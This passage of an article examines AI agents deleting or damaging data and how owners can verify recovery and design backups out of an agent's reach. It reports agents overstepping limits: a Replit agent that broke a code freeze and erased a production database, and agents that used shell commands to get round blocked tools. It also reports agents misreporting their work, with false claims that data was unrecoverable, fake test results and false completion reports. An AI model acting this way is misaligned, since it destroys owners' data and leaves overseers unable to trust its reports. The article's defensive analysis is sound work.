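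Railway describes its disaster backups as protection against equipment and site failures. When a customer validly requests deletion, a provider may instead have good reasons to destroy the remaining copies quickly, since most customers who delete data want it gone and privacy law may require it. An owner can't include these copies in a guarantee unless the provider states how long it keeps them and how soon it will restore them.

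A version history that the owner can use directly avoids this dependence. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Dropbox, which keeps online copies of files from a user's computer, normally copies deletions too, but it also keeps earlier versions for a time, and Baude restored everything from those. Tom's Hardware reported the recovery two days after the deletion, in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

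Cross writes that the version history was well outside Claude's reach. That is plausible but not established, because Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model was involved or how it had access to the files. An agent that could use Baude's web browser might also have been able to reach the Dropbox account.

### Less certain cases from 2026

In a developer's account from September, Cross reports that the developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project and leave the original alone. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 files from the original in 103 seconds, along with the local Git history. At about 466 files a second, a person watching could not have saved much by stopping it.

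The reported cause was a Windows directory junction, a folder entry that leads to a different folder. A program that follows a junction inside a test copy can delete files in the original. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause in its headline. But Cross says nobody has independently verified the account, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* also calls the deletion alleged. Cross doesn't say whether the developer recovered anything.

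Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only some of the data.

The most widely reported loss of the autumn probably didn't involve an agent. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. According to the claim, as summarised by Örn (2026) in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the production company gave an agent access to the server, and it deleted the project beyond recovery, along with many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, attributes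 the story to the same sources and adds that the premiere had been due on 22 November.

TV4 then investigated and found that human error had deleted the show and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* reports the same denial. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named executive describing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources.

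The original version spread anyway. On the first day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated AI's role as disputed. A day later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gave TV4's explanation in the subheading, but the body told the story as if an agent had deleted the season. Someone compiling incidents from news reports could easily count this as one caused by an agent.

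The edit really was lost, and the premiere has moved to 2027. The raw footage survived, so the production team can cut the series again, but they can't restore the original edit. The failed backup would have had the same effect if an agent had deleted the files.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Single cases can't show which kinds of damage are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, collects 290 public incident reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for settings that let an agent act without asking. The researchers used their findings to design YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review.

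Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where users report problems with software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). The 290 reports cover 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

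The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They first labelled the causes and effects in 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290. They used the agent's labels to check their own for the first 100 and as a draft for the others. They reviewed its output and refined their definitions as they went.

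The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding unknown values for each question. Overwriting or otherwise changing files was the most common type of harm (44%), ahead of deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). Overwriting can be harder to spot than deletion because the file is still there. One agent replaced source code with placeholder text, and a later backup of that file would have saved the placeholder.

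In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Restoring from a backup that covers more than the project could in principle repair all of this except the leaked secrets. In one report, an agent installing a connection to another tool corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing all the user's server configurations and tokens.

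Zhong and colleagues also recorded how easily people recovered, where the outcome was known:

| Outcome | Share of known cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy recovery | 31% | A Git command brings back the old file |
| Recovery with substantial effort | 29% | The user restores from backups |
| Partial loss | 17% | Work not yet committed to Git |
| Total loss | 23% | Personal data with no backup |

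Some data was permanently lost in 40% of these cases. Most of those cases involved files on people's own computers. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered data because their cloud providers held hidden copies, but no such copy exists for files kept only on a laptop.

Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never did. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since people can't report damage they haven't found. The cases users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved credential theft.

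### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. They found the model at fault in 168 (58%), the harness in 218 (75%) and the user's review in 105 (36%). The counts overlap because one report can have several causes.

Most often, the agent took an action that didn't match what the user wanted (130 reports). Some agents deleted files when the user had asked them to archive or rename them. Others did more than the user wanted, such as one that was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code. Small errors in a command could also do great damage. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped "~" in a shell means the home directory.

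In 56 reports the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes this was because the harness had dropped the instruction when shortening a long conversation to save space, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix. Another 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

The harness counted as a cause when its protections failed or didn't suit the work. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around limits on its other tools, for example by deleting a file with a shell command after the harness blocked its deletion tool. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. Such a filter can block the usual delete command but miss a line of Python that does the same thing.

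Protections that were too strict also caused harm, because users turned them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Users contributed mostly by approving actions automatically (80 reports), often when they were tired of answering prompts. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Someone who approves the command `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever that script contains. Grigorev faced a similar problem at DataTalks.Club. The agent gave a reasonable argument for using Terraform, but what Terraform would remove was listed in a file that Grigorev hadn't seen the agent replace.

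Sorting incidents into these categories takes judgement, especially for the harness. Almost any accident could count as a harness failure if a stricter harness would have stopped it, and Zhong and colleagues were proposing their own new safeguard. The individual mechanisms are better supported than the totals, because a single good report can show that an agent got round a filter.

### What incident reports leave out

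None of these sources counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the 158 incidents from those two years don't show how likely an agent is to destroy data, or which products are more likely to do it. Claude Code appears more than three times as often as Copilot, but that also depends on how many people use each one, what access they give it and where they complain.

People are more likely to write about a disaster than about a bad edit they reversed with one command, so easy recoveries are probably more common in practice than the 31% in the study. But hidden damage also goes unreported until someone finds it, and counting it would lower the share of easy recoveries.

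Many reports also appear before the outcome is final. A researcher relying on Crane's post of 25 April would have recorded the PocketOS case as a loss of three months of data, but two days later the correct entry was a full recovery. Unless researchers revisit old reports, their figures will miss late recoveries and losses discovered only after the restore.

Many accounts come from one party, usually the person who lost the data. PocketOS is unusual because the provider, Railway, also published its version, but the two accounts don't establish which backup Railway used. The provider's audit log, the agent's full transcript and a check of the storage would settle more than another account. Larger collections don't solve this problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security products, and its cases may overlap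 with those collected by Zhong and colleagues.

The reports have the least information about attackers who use agents to destroy data. The prompt injections that Zhong and colleagues describe led to stolen secrets or lasting access to the victim's machine, but not to deleted backups. An attacker with that access could delete the backups later, and the victim might then report an ordinary break-in without knowing that an agent had let the attacker in.

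## When a model says the data cannot be recovered

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database and wrongly told the customer that a rollback was impossible. The case is a good reason to check the storage before believing such a claim, although the published record doesn't explain why the agent made it.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded the SaaStr community, was testing Replit's agent by building an app around a database of business contacts. The app and its database were both on Replit, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which quotes Fast Company's article on the case. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack.

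By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code freeze and directed that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The AI Incident Database's *Report 5577* (2025), a copy of an article from Tom's Hardware, recounts that the agent ran database commands anyway and destroyed the live records. When asked why, it said it had "panicked". Analytics India Magazine describes screenshots in which the agent explained that it had seen an empty database and assumed its change would be safe. Apparently only the instruction enforced the freeze, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

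Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback didn't support databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's introductory documentation had already described this feature. A rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses "any database changes", according to the passage quoted by The Stack.

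Fast Company credits Replit with recovering the data, while Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. Both can be true, since Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the deletion. None of these reports gives a count of the records after the rollback, so the evidence that all the data was recovered is Lemkin's own statement. The usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, come from the agent's own account of the deletion.

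Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known more at the time, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion and found it was wrong.

### What Replit's fix changed

Purvis said the agent had "hallucinated", meaning it made up a false statement. To fix this, Replit made the agent search the company's documentation before answering. This should help if the agent had been relying on general knowledge from its training, because Replit can update a web page much faster than anyone can retrain a model.

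The right answer has changed since 2025. Replit has separated development databases from production ones, and a checkpoint rollback no longer restores production data. An agent that had learned from Lemkin's case would now make the opposite mistake by promising that a rollback would restore that data. Production data now needs a point-in-time restore, which is on by default with a seven-day window, according to Replit's current documentation.

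However, documentation can't show what a particular customer's storage contains. Someone with access to the settings may have cut the window to six hours or disabled it, and lengthening it afterwards doesn't restore expired history. Replit also skips its scheduled daily backups while an inactive database is archived. An agent that reads the documentation correctly still has to check which of these conditions apply.

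The fix also depends on the agent searching at the right moment, choosing the page about production and reporting it accurately. An attacker could interfere with any of these steps by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. An owner can look at the history in Replit's database tool without involving the agent.

### Why a report of loss is weak evidence

An agent can list only the copies that its principal has permission to see. The provider may hold others that even the owner can't see, as happened with PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Some interfaces return an empty list instead of an error when the caller lacks permission, so the agent gets the same output as if no copy existed.

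The agent may also generalise from other products. Many undo features restore files but not databases, so an agent could reasonably guess that an unfamiliar platform's rollback works the same way. The Replit agent's claim fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that the model reasoned this way.

An agent often has no record of what its commands did. It sees each command and its printed output, which may not include the files the command changed. In a long session, the harness may also have dropped the relevant output to save space. In one of the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. If an agent doesn't know what it deleted, it can't work out what is left.

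The user's question can influence the answer too. Lemkin asked whether the agent had "deleted our entire database without permission", and it agreed and listed its failings. When someone asked it to score its behaviour, it rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. These answers show how the model responds to an accusation, but they don't record which database versions it destroyed.

Often the agent doesn't report any damage. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. The false accounts included fake test results and, in one case, invented recovery steps. In one of the more useful replies, the agent told the user that recovery would need "whatever backups you have", which left open whether the data could be recovered.

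### Error and deception

A model's false statement can be a mistake or deception, though Zhong and colleagues describe the agents in the 11% as lying, and Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie". The statement is a mistake if the model had no information to the contrary or misread what it had. It is deception if the model recognised that the statement was false, or that it had no grounds for it, and presented it as true anyway.

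Checking the storage can show that a model's statement was false, but not why the model made it. The transcript can show whether the agent had already received contrary evidence, such as a list that included last night's snapshot. The model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, may show whether it considered that evidence.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, describes GPT-5.6 Sol editing a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation "even though it knew it had not". When challenged, the model found that the script had simply been given the expected answer. The quoted words come from an automated monitor, and OpenAI judges such cases by the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought is stronger evidence of deception than a false statement alone, but the judgment still depends on how the monitor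 interpreted the text.

The chain of thought can also look honest when the final answer isn't. In tests with impossible tasks or faulty tools, OpenAI found cases where GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to say so, but still presented unverified work as complete in its final response. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed this. In its safety overview for the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

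Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was unsure about. An agent could make the same mistake by stating that no copy of the data exists when it has only failed to find one. A developer's instructions can also lead a model to make false claims. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with some system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false.

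In Lemkin's case, the evidence shows only that the statement was false. The Stack notes that he didn't post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and the published accounts don't include the model's reasoning. Replit's explanation could be right, but an outsider can't confirm it.

The owner can look for copies before settling this, because the check is the same either way. The answer matters more when the owner is deciding whether to keep using the agent, or when an attacker may be involved. Someone demanding a ransom would benefit if the victim's agent reported that no backups had survived.

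### How often agents misreport their work

Researchers have mostly measured false claims of success. None of the studies below gives a rate for false claims that data is lost, but they do show how often an agent's report does not match its own records.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read at once. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. In total, 80.4% were misleading.

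This measure compares the agent's final response with its recorded tool calls, so it requires no judgement about intent, although another model did classify the wording of the responses. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real work with the records of the sessions that produced them. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. The researchers also built a detector that found about 87% of such claims by checking reports against the agent's earlier actions. But such a detector can only use what the session recorded. In a separate set of 395 disputed claims, the researchers left 56 unresolved because the records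 didn't establish the state of the work.

Users catch many of these errors themselves. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. The agent had reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of them. Few episodes of any kind had a visible resolution. Among those that did, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91.49% of cases and corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

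Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of episodes as the overall rate of problems fell. Neither code editor sessions nor command-line sessions showed a statistically significant rise on their own, so agents may not be reporting less accurately than before. Yang and colleagues used some of the same sessions, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Developers' own tests give mixed results. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet when Smyth and colleagues tested file reviews, Fable 5 left 53 of 100 incomplete and was misleading about 40 of those. OpenAI's simulations of ChatGPT conversations predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. None of these tests covered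 reports after a deletion, and a low rate in one setting doesn't show that a model will report accurately in that one.

### The value of checking

Even a fairly informative statement can leave a good chance of recovery. As an illustration, suppose that 60% of losses are recoverable. Suppose also that the model says "unrecoverable" in 50% of recoverable cases and 90% of unrecoverable ones. The 60% matches the share of cases with a known outcome in which Zhong and colleagues found that users could recover the data, but the other two figures are invented because nobody has measured them. In 1,000 losses, the numbers would be:

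| | Model says "unrecoverable" | Model doesn't say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Unrecoverable | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The chance of recovery after the model has said "unrecoverable" is:

300 ÷ 660 ≈ 45%

The statement lowers the chance from 60% to 45%, which is far from ruling recovery out.

Now suppose that a check takes 3 hours and rebuilding the data by hand takes 200. An owner who believes the model spends 200 hours. An owner who checks first spends 3 hours and then has to rebuild in about 55% of cases, for an average of:

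3 + (360 ÷ 660) × 200 ≈ 112 hours

This assumes that the check always finds a usable copy if there is one, and that restoring the copy takes little extra time. If the check found only half of the usable copies, it would still save about 42 hours on average.

The check is worth doing whenever the chance of finding a usable copy is above 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. If the other figures stay the same and the check finds every usable copy, skipping it makes sense only if the model wrongly says "unrecoverable" in fewer than about 1% of recoverable cases. Even if only 10% of losses were recoverable, the chance of finding a usable copy after the model says "unrecoverable" would be about 6%, which is still above the 1.5% threshold.

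A model's false claim that data cannot be recovered can also become true if the owner delays looking for copies. At 40 hours a week, 200 hours of rebuilding takes five weeks, but Replit's default history lasts seven days. An owner who starts rebuilding and looks for copies only when the work proves too hard may find that the good ones have expired.

### Checking the storage

The order of the steps matters, because some recovery methods destroy evidence that others need.

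1. Stop the agent and everything else that writes to the data. This includes subagents, commands still running in the background, and scheduled jobs, especially any that delete old backups. If customers can still place orders, take the shop offline or make it read-only.

2. Preserve the disk and the logs. Take a snapshot of the damaged volume, and copy the agent's transcript, the database logs and the provider's audit log somewhere the agent can't reach. Extend the retention period of existing copies if possible.

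3. List the copies with a principal that the agent doesn't hold, from a machine that it hasn't used. Look in every account and region, and note when each copy was made and how large it is. If the list is empty, confirm that the login has permission to see backups.

4. Ask the provider whether it holds copies that customers can't see, how old they are and when it will delete them. Ask it to suspend that deletion. It is best to send this request as soon as someone notices the loss, since a reply may take hours.

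5. Restore the most promising copy to a separate place, such as a new server, and leave the damaged original alone.

6. Compare the restored data with what it should contain, using counts and checksums. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the contents will change it.

On Replit, changing the database credentials may hide all history from before the change, so revoking the agent's own access is safer than changing the database password, if the two are separate. If an attacker may have the password, the owner has to change it quickly, but should first use any existing access to the history if that causes no dangerous delay.

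Replit's production restore also shows why the fifth step calls for a separate place. It replaces the live data, and afterwards the owner can restore to an earlier moment but not a later one. Before restoring, the owner can use Replit's read-only view of past tables and rows to find the right moment. Restoring a scheduled daily backup keeps the replaced data, but only Replit's support staff can bring it back.

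The comparison needs figures from outside the damaged system. In the online shop, the payment company's records might show 8,214 paid orders up to midnight. If the restored table has only 8,190, 24 are missing. Even if the counts match, the owner should compare the amounts, because the contents could still be wrong. For product photos and other files that rarely change, the owner can compare checksums with a list saved before the damage. A checksum of the whole orders table is less useful because the table changes with every sale, so it would be better to compare only older orders that should have stayed the same.

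If these steps find nothing, the owner can state which copies they looked for, where, when and with which login. That is much better evidence than the agent's statement, but the owner shouldn't treat the loss as final until the provider has answered.

### Recovery attempts by the agent

An agent that has just deleted something will often offer to fix it. On an ordinary disk, deleting a file usually removes its entry from the folder and marks the space as free, but the contents remain until something else uses that space. If the agent installs a recovery program on that disk, downloads a fresh copy of the project or writes a long log, it may overwrite the contents it is trying to recover. Some solid-state drives clear freed space soon after a deletion, which gives the owner even less time.

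Similar problems arise in databases and online storage. An agent might recreate a missing table and load an old export into it, and new orders would then mix with old ones. If a storage service keeps only the last ten versions of a file, saving ten failed repairs will displace the last good version.

An agent may replace lost data with invented data. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents overwriting real content with generated content, and Lemkin had complained about made-up data in Replit before the deletion. In the shop, an agent could fill the orders table with 8,214 plausible rows, which would pass a check that only counts rows. A model that helps search the logs should work on a copy and have no permission to write to the original.

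### "A backup exists" and "everything is restored"

An agent's reassurances, such as "a backup exists", need the same check. The agent may have run a backup command that failed halfway, saved the wrong database, or put the copy on the volume it is about to delete. The owner should find the copy with a separate login and restore it somewhere else before the agent does anything risky.

An agent's report that "everything is restored" can be false even when the agent did real work and ran a test that passed. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported the production service "deployed and healthy", but the successful check's output showed an older version, and the new one hadn't started. Another agent in the study tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said that the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried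 it. After a restore, an agent could make the same kind of mistake by testing the development database and reporting that production is back.

The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues suggest that asking an agent to check every table doesn't solve the problem. When they required the main agent to delegate to subagents, it covered more files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. A fixed script that prints each table's row count is more reliable, provided the agent can't edit the script or its output.

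Wrongly reporting that everything is restored may do more harm than wrongly reporting that data is unrecoverable. The owner may reopen the shop, delete the damaged volume to save money and let the older backups expire. If someone finds a missing table a month later, there may be nothing left to restore it from. The owner should keep the old copies until the comparison is complete.

### Statements from people

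People also repeat claims about storage that they haven't checked. In Lemkin's case, Analytics India Magazine reported that "there was no way to reverse the operation", repeating the agent's false claim as fact. A support engineer may be looking at the same incomplete list as the customer, and an administrator who is certain about the nightly backups may be remembering a schedule that has since changed.

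Company statements need checking too. NDTV reports that Masad said Replit had backups that could be restored with one click. Lemkin's rollback supports that claim for his project on that day, but another customer would still have to check their own settings and try a restore.

When a person or an agent says whether data can be recovered, it helps to ask which copy they looked at, with which login, and when. If an administrator names last night's snapshot and shows the log of a successful restore, the owner can check the claim within minutes. If the answer is that there are no copies, the owner should ask where the person or agent looked and whether their login could have seen copies held by the provider.

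## Storage design: keeping copies out of the agent's reach

The copies used to restore PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were out of the agents' reach, but neither owner had planned it that way. An owner can set up the same protection deliberately and check it before anything goes wrong.

### The independence condition

The check starts with a list of every principal that the agent can act as or obtain. A copy is independent of the agent if no sequence of operations open to those principals can do any of the following before the copy's retention period ends:

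- delete, overwrite or encrypt the copy
- shorten its retention period
- destroy the key that decrypts it
- block its restoration

The list begins with the harness's login and any credentials on the agent's machine. The owner then adds every principal that these give access to, such as a role that one of them may assume, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. If the agent in the online shop can read a settings file that contains a cloud token, and the token can be used to create an administrator, that administrator belongs on the list too.

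The condition refers to sequences because some protections fail only after two or more steps. A principal that can't delete a backup may be able to grant itself that permission. Waiting also counts as a step, since an agent can schedule a key's destruction today and succeed a week later if nobody notices.

The owner can test the condition by reviewing the permissions of each principal on the list and then trying the operations on a disposable copy. A refused deletion shows only that one method is blocked, so trials can't replace the review. The owner should repeat both whenever the agent gets a new tool or login.

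The condition covers only copies that already exist. An agent that controls the live database can usually stop or corrupt new ones, so the owner also needs an alert that goes off when an expected copy doesn't arrive and that the agent can't disable.

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment on access to backups. They backed up the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and then ran a restore. When the agent's own user account could reach the backups, the restore worked after ordinary corruption but failed after an attack that also destroyed the backups. When a separate user account owned the backups, the restore worked in both cases. Protected backups also restored the exact original contents in all eight attacks of a further test. The permissions made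 this result predictable, but it confirms that the restore procedure was sound and that the outcome depended only on access to the backups.

### Self-securing storage

Researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents. *Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) proposed a storage device that protects data from the computer using it. The concern was that intruders who take over an operating system can delete files, alter logs and bypass any version history the system keeps. The proposed design keeps the version history inside the storage device, which runs its own software and accepts only a small set of commands.

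When the computer overwrites or deletes a file, the device moves the old version into a "history pool". It keeps that version for at least a fixed time, called the detection window, whatever commands the computer sends. It also logs every request. To restore a file, someone asks the device to create a new current version by copying the old one. This doesn't destroy the version it replaces, so a mistaken restore can be undone too.

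The device saves a version at every change, whereas most versioning systems wait until a program closes the file. Strunk and colleagues reasoned that a compromised computer can't be relied on to mark where one version ends and the next begins. Frequent snapshots would be weaker because they would miss a file that an intruder created and deleted between two snapshots, and would save legitimate work only if it still existed when the next snapshot was taken.

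Some necessary commands are dangerous, such as changing the detection window or erasing part of the history. The device accepts these only through separate administrative access, which could require a physical switch on the device or a well-protected cryptographic key. Someone with every ordinary password on the main computer still couldn't issue them. The online shop lacks this separation.

The window's length depends on the size of the history pool and how much the computer writes each day. Strunk and colleagues calculated from earlier studies of file servers that a 10 GB pool would hold about 70 days of history at 143 MB a day, but only 10 days at 1 GB a day. They estimated that compression and storing only the differences between versions would make the window about five times longer. In their prototype, the basic overhead of the protection reduced performance by less than 13% compared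 with similar unprotected systems, although clearing out expired versions could roughly halve the speed in the worst case.

An intruder can shorten the window by writing junk. At 100 MB per second, an agent would fill a 1 TB pool in under three hours. The device could then discard the oldest versions, but those may be the good ones. It could stop saving versions, which would hide whatever the intruder did next, or refuse new writes, which would stop everyone's work. Strunk and colleagues proposed detecting the flood early and slowing down the machine responsible, to give a person time to step in. They left open how well this would work in practice. In a 2002 follow-up, *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage*, Strunk, Goodson and colleagues also used the device's view of incoming requests to look for signs of an intrusion.

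A single device can still burn or break, and anyone with the administrative key can erase its history. Cloud providers now offer most of the device's protections as separate features, which the owner has to choose and combine.

### Separate accounts

Each cloud account has its own users and permissions, so a token for the shop's main account can't normally delete anything in another one. PocketOS had no such separation, because its backups belonged to the volume that the agent deleted. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can also restore these backups only into the same project and environment. Even if a backup survived the deletion of its project, it might therefore be impossible to restore.

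Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that because an agent needs broad authority to be useful, backups in the same account, under the same roles, are a poor last resort. Snowflake sells write-once backups, but the argument holds for any provider.

A separate account doesn't help if a principal on the agent's list can get into it. This can happen if the backup account trusts a role in the main account, an administrator controls both accounts, or the owner has saved both passwords on the laptop where the agent runs.

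AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a stronger form of separation, in which the copies sit in an account that belongs to AWS's backup service. Only permissions separate the vault from the customer's other systems, although "air gap" usually means there is no network connection. The owner can share the vault with another account, which can then view and restore the copies directly.

Storing a second copy costs more. AWS lets customers save money by keeping their only backup in the air-gapped vault, though it recommends further copies in another region for resilience. With a single copy, the shop would have no other backup to restore from if that copy were faulty.

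### Pulling copies instead of pushing them

If the shop's server pushes backups to the vault, it needs a vault credential, which the agent may be able to find. Depending on its permissions, that credential might let the agent delete or replace old backups. The server also controls which data is sent.

If the vault pulls the data instead, it holds a credential for reading the database, and the server needs no credential for the vault. As in self-securing storage, the computer that may be compromised doesn't control which data is kept. But the vault's credential gives read access to all the shop's data, so the owner has to protect it as carefully as the database.

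A copy pulled by the vault can still contain whatever the agent wrote before the pull, and the agent may be able to stop new copies by revoking the vault's access. Security rules can also block copies unintentionally. When AWS copies a server image to an air-gapped vault, it briefly shares the image with its own service account. AWS warns that if a customer has an automated rule that cancels unexpected sharing, the copy will fail unless the customer adds an exception.

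AWS's copy jobs fall between pushing and pulling, because an AWS service moves the data but acts through a role in the source account. An agent that can edit that role could stop the copying, even if it can't change or delete the copies already in the vault.

### Write-once retention

Write-once storage blocks any attempt to alter or delete a copy until its retention period ends, but some kinds let an administrator override this. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the two modes available in S3, Amazon's file storage service. In compliance mode, no user can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who has the most power over the account. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can do both. The request must also include an explicit instruction to bypass the lock, but Amazon's web console adds this by default, so anyone with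 the permission can delete a locked version there without an extra step.

Governance mode can therefore stop an agent only if no principal on its list has the bypass permission or could obtain it. AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts* describes the same weakness in disk snapshots locked in governance mode, which authorised users can unlock at any time. Microsoft similarly explains that an "enabled" immutable vault in its Azure cloud blocks operations that could lose backups, but an administrator can turn the setting off. The setting is permanent only in the "enabled and locked" state.

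In AWS's backup service, a compliance lock becomes permanent only after a grace period that the customer sets, with a minimum of three days. Until then, someone with sufficient permissions can remove it. The vault's status is already "locked" during this time, so the owner should also check that the lock date has passed. AWS notes that leaving one parameter out of the command creates a governance lock instead.

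A lock in S3 protects one version of a file, but an agent can still add new versions. An ordinary delete request also succeeds, but it only adds a marker that makes the file look deleted. The agent might then report that it deleted the backup, and the owner might not see the file in a normal listing. The locked version is still there, but the owner has to list all versions to find it.

Whoever uploads a file can set its retention period, which overrides the default for that storage area. An agent that uploads its own backups could set one day instead of 30. The owner can prevent this with a rule that sets a minimum.

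A permanent lock makes mistakes expensive. AWS warns that if a backup's retention is set to "Always" when the grace period ends, nobody can ever delete it and the charges continue. An agent with permission to add files could also fill the storage with junk that the owner must pay for until the lock expires. A maximum retention period limits both costs.

Locks also preserve bad copies. If damage goes unnoticed for longer than the retention period, every copy left in the vault will contain it. Keeping one copy a month for a year would help, but storage would cost more. Someone would still have to work out which copy is good, and Chen, Denis and colleagues left that problem unsolved in their tests of protected backups.

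Closing an AWS account can delete its backups even if they are under a compliance lock. AWS suspends the account for 90 days and then deletes the contents of its backup vaults, so a copy with a year left on its lock would be deleted about nine months early. Keeping a copy with a different provider protects against this and against the failure of the first provider, but it adds another bill and another set of credentials to secure.

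### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion gives the owner time to reverse a deletion. Railway, for example, now allows two days. The delay starts when someone deletes the data, so a backup of any age gets the full period. A write-once lock usually runs from the day the copy was made, so on an old copy it may be about to expire.

Azure's soft delete feature keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default, and customers can extend this to 180. According to Microsoft's *About enhanced soft delete for Azure Backup*, turning soft delete off immediately removes any backups already waiting for deletion. An agent with enough permissions could therefore destroy backups by deleting them and then turning soft delete off. An "always-on" setting permanently prevents this, and in some regions Microsoft no longer allows customers to disable soft delete.

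Delayed deletion doesn't help if the owner notices too late, or if the agent corrupts a file without deleting anything and the storage keeps no old versions.

S3's "variable retention" combines delayed deletion with a lock. Nobody can delete a file while a hold is in place, and after someone releases the hold, the file stays locked for a fixed period, for example 30 days. In compliance mode, if an agent released the hold, the owner would have those 30 days to notice. An ordinary S3 legal hold has no such delay, so anyone with permission to remove it could do so and delete the file at once, unless another lock applied.

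### Approval by a second person

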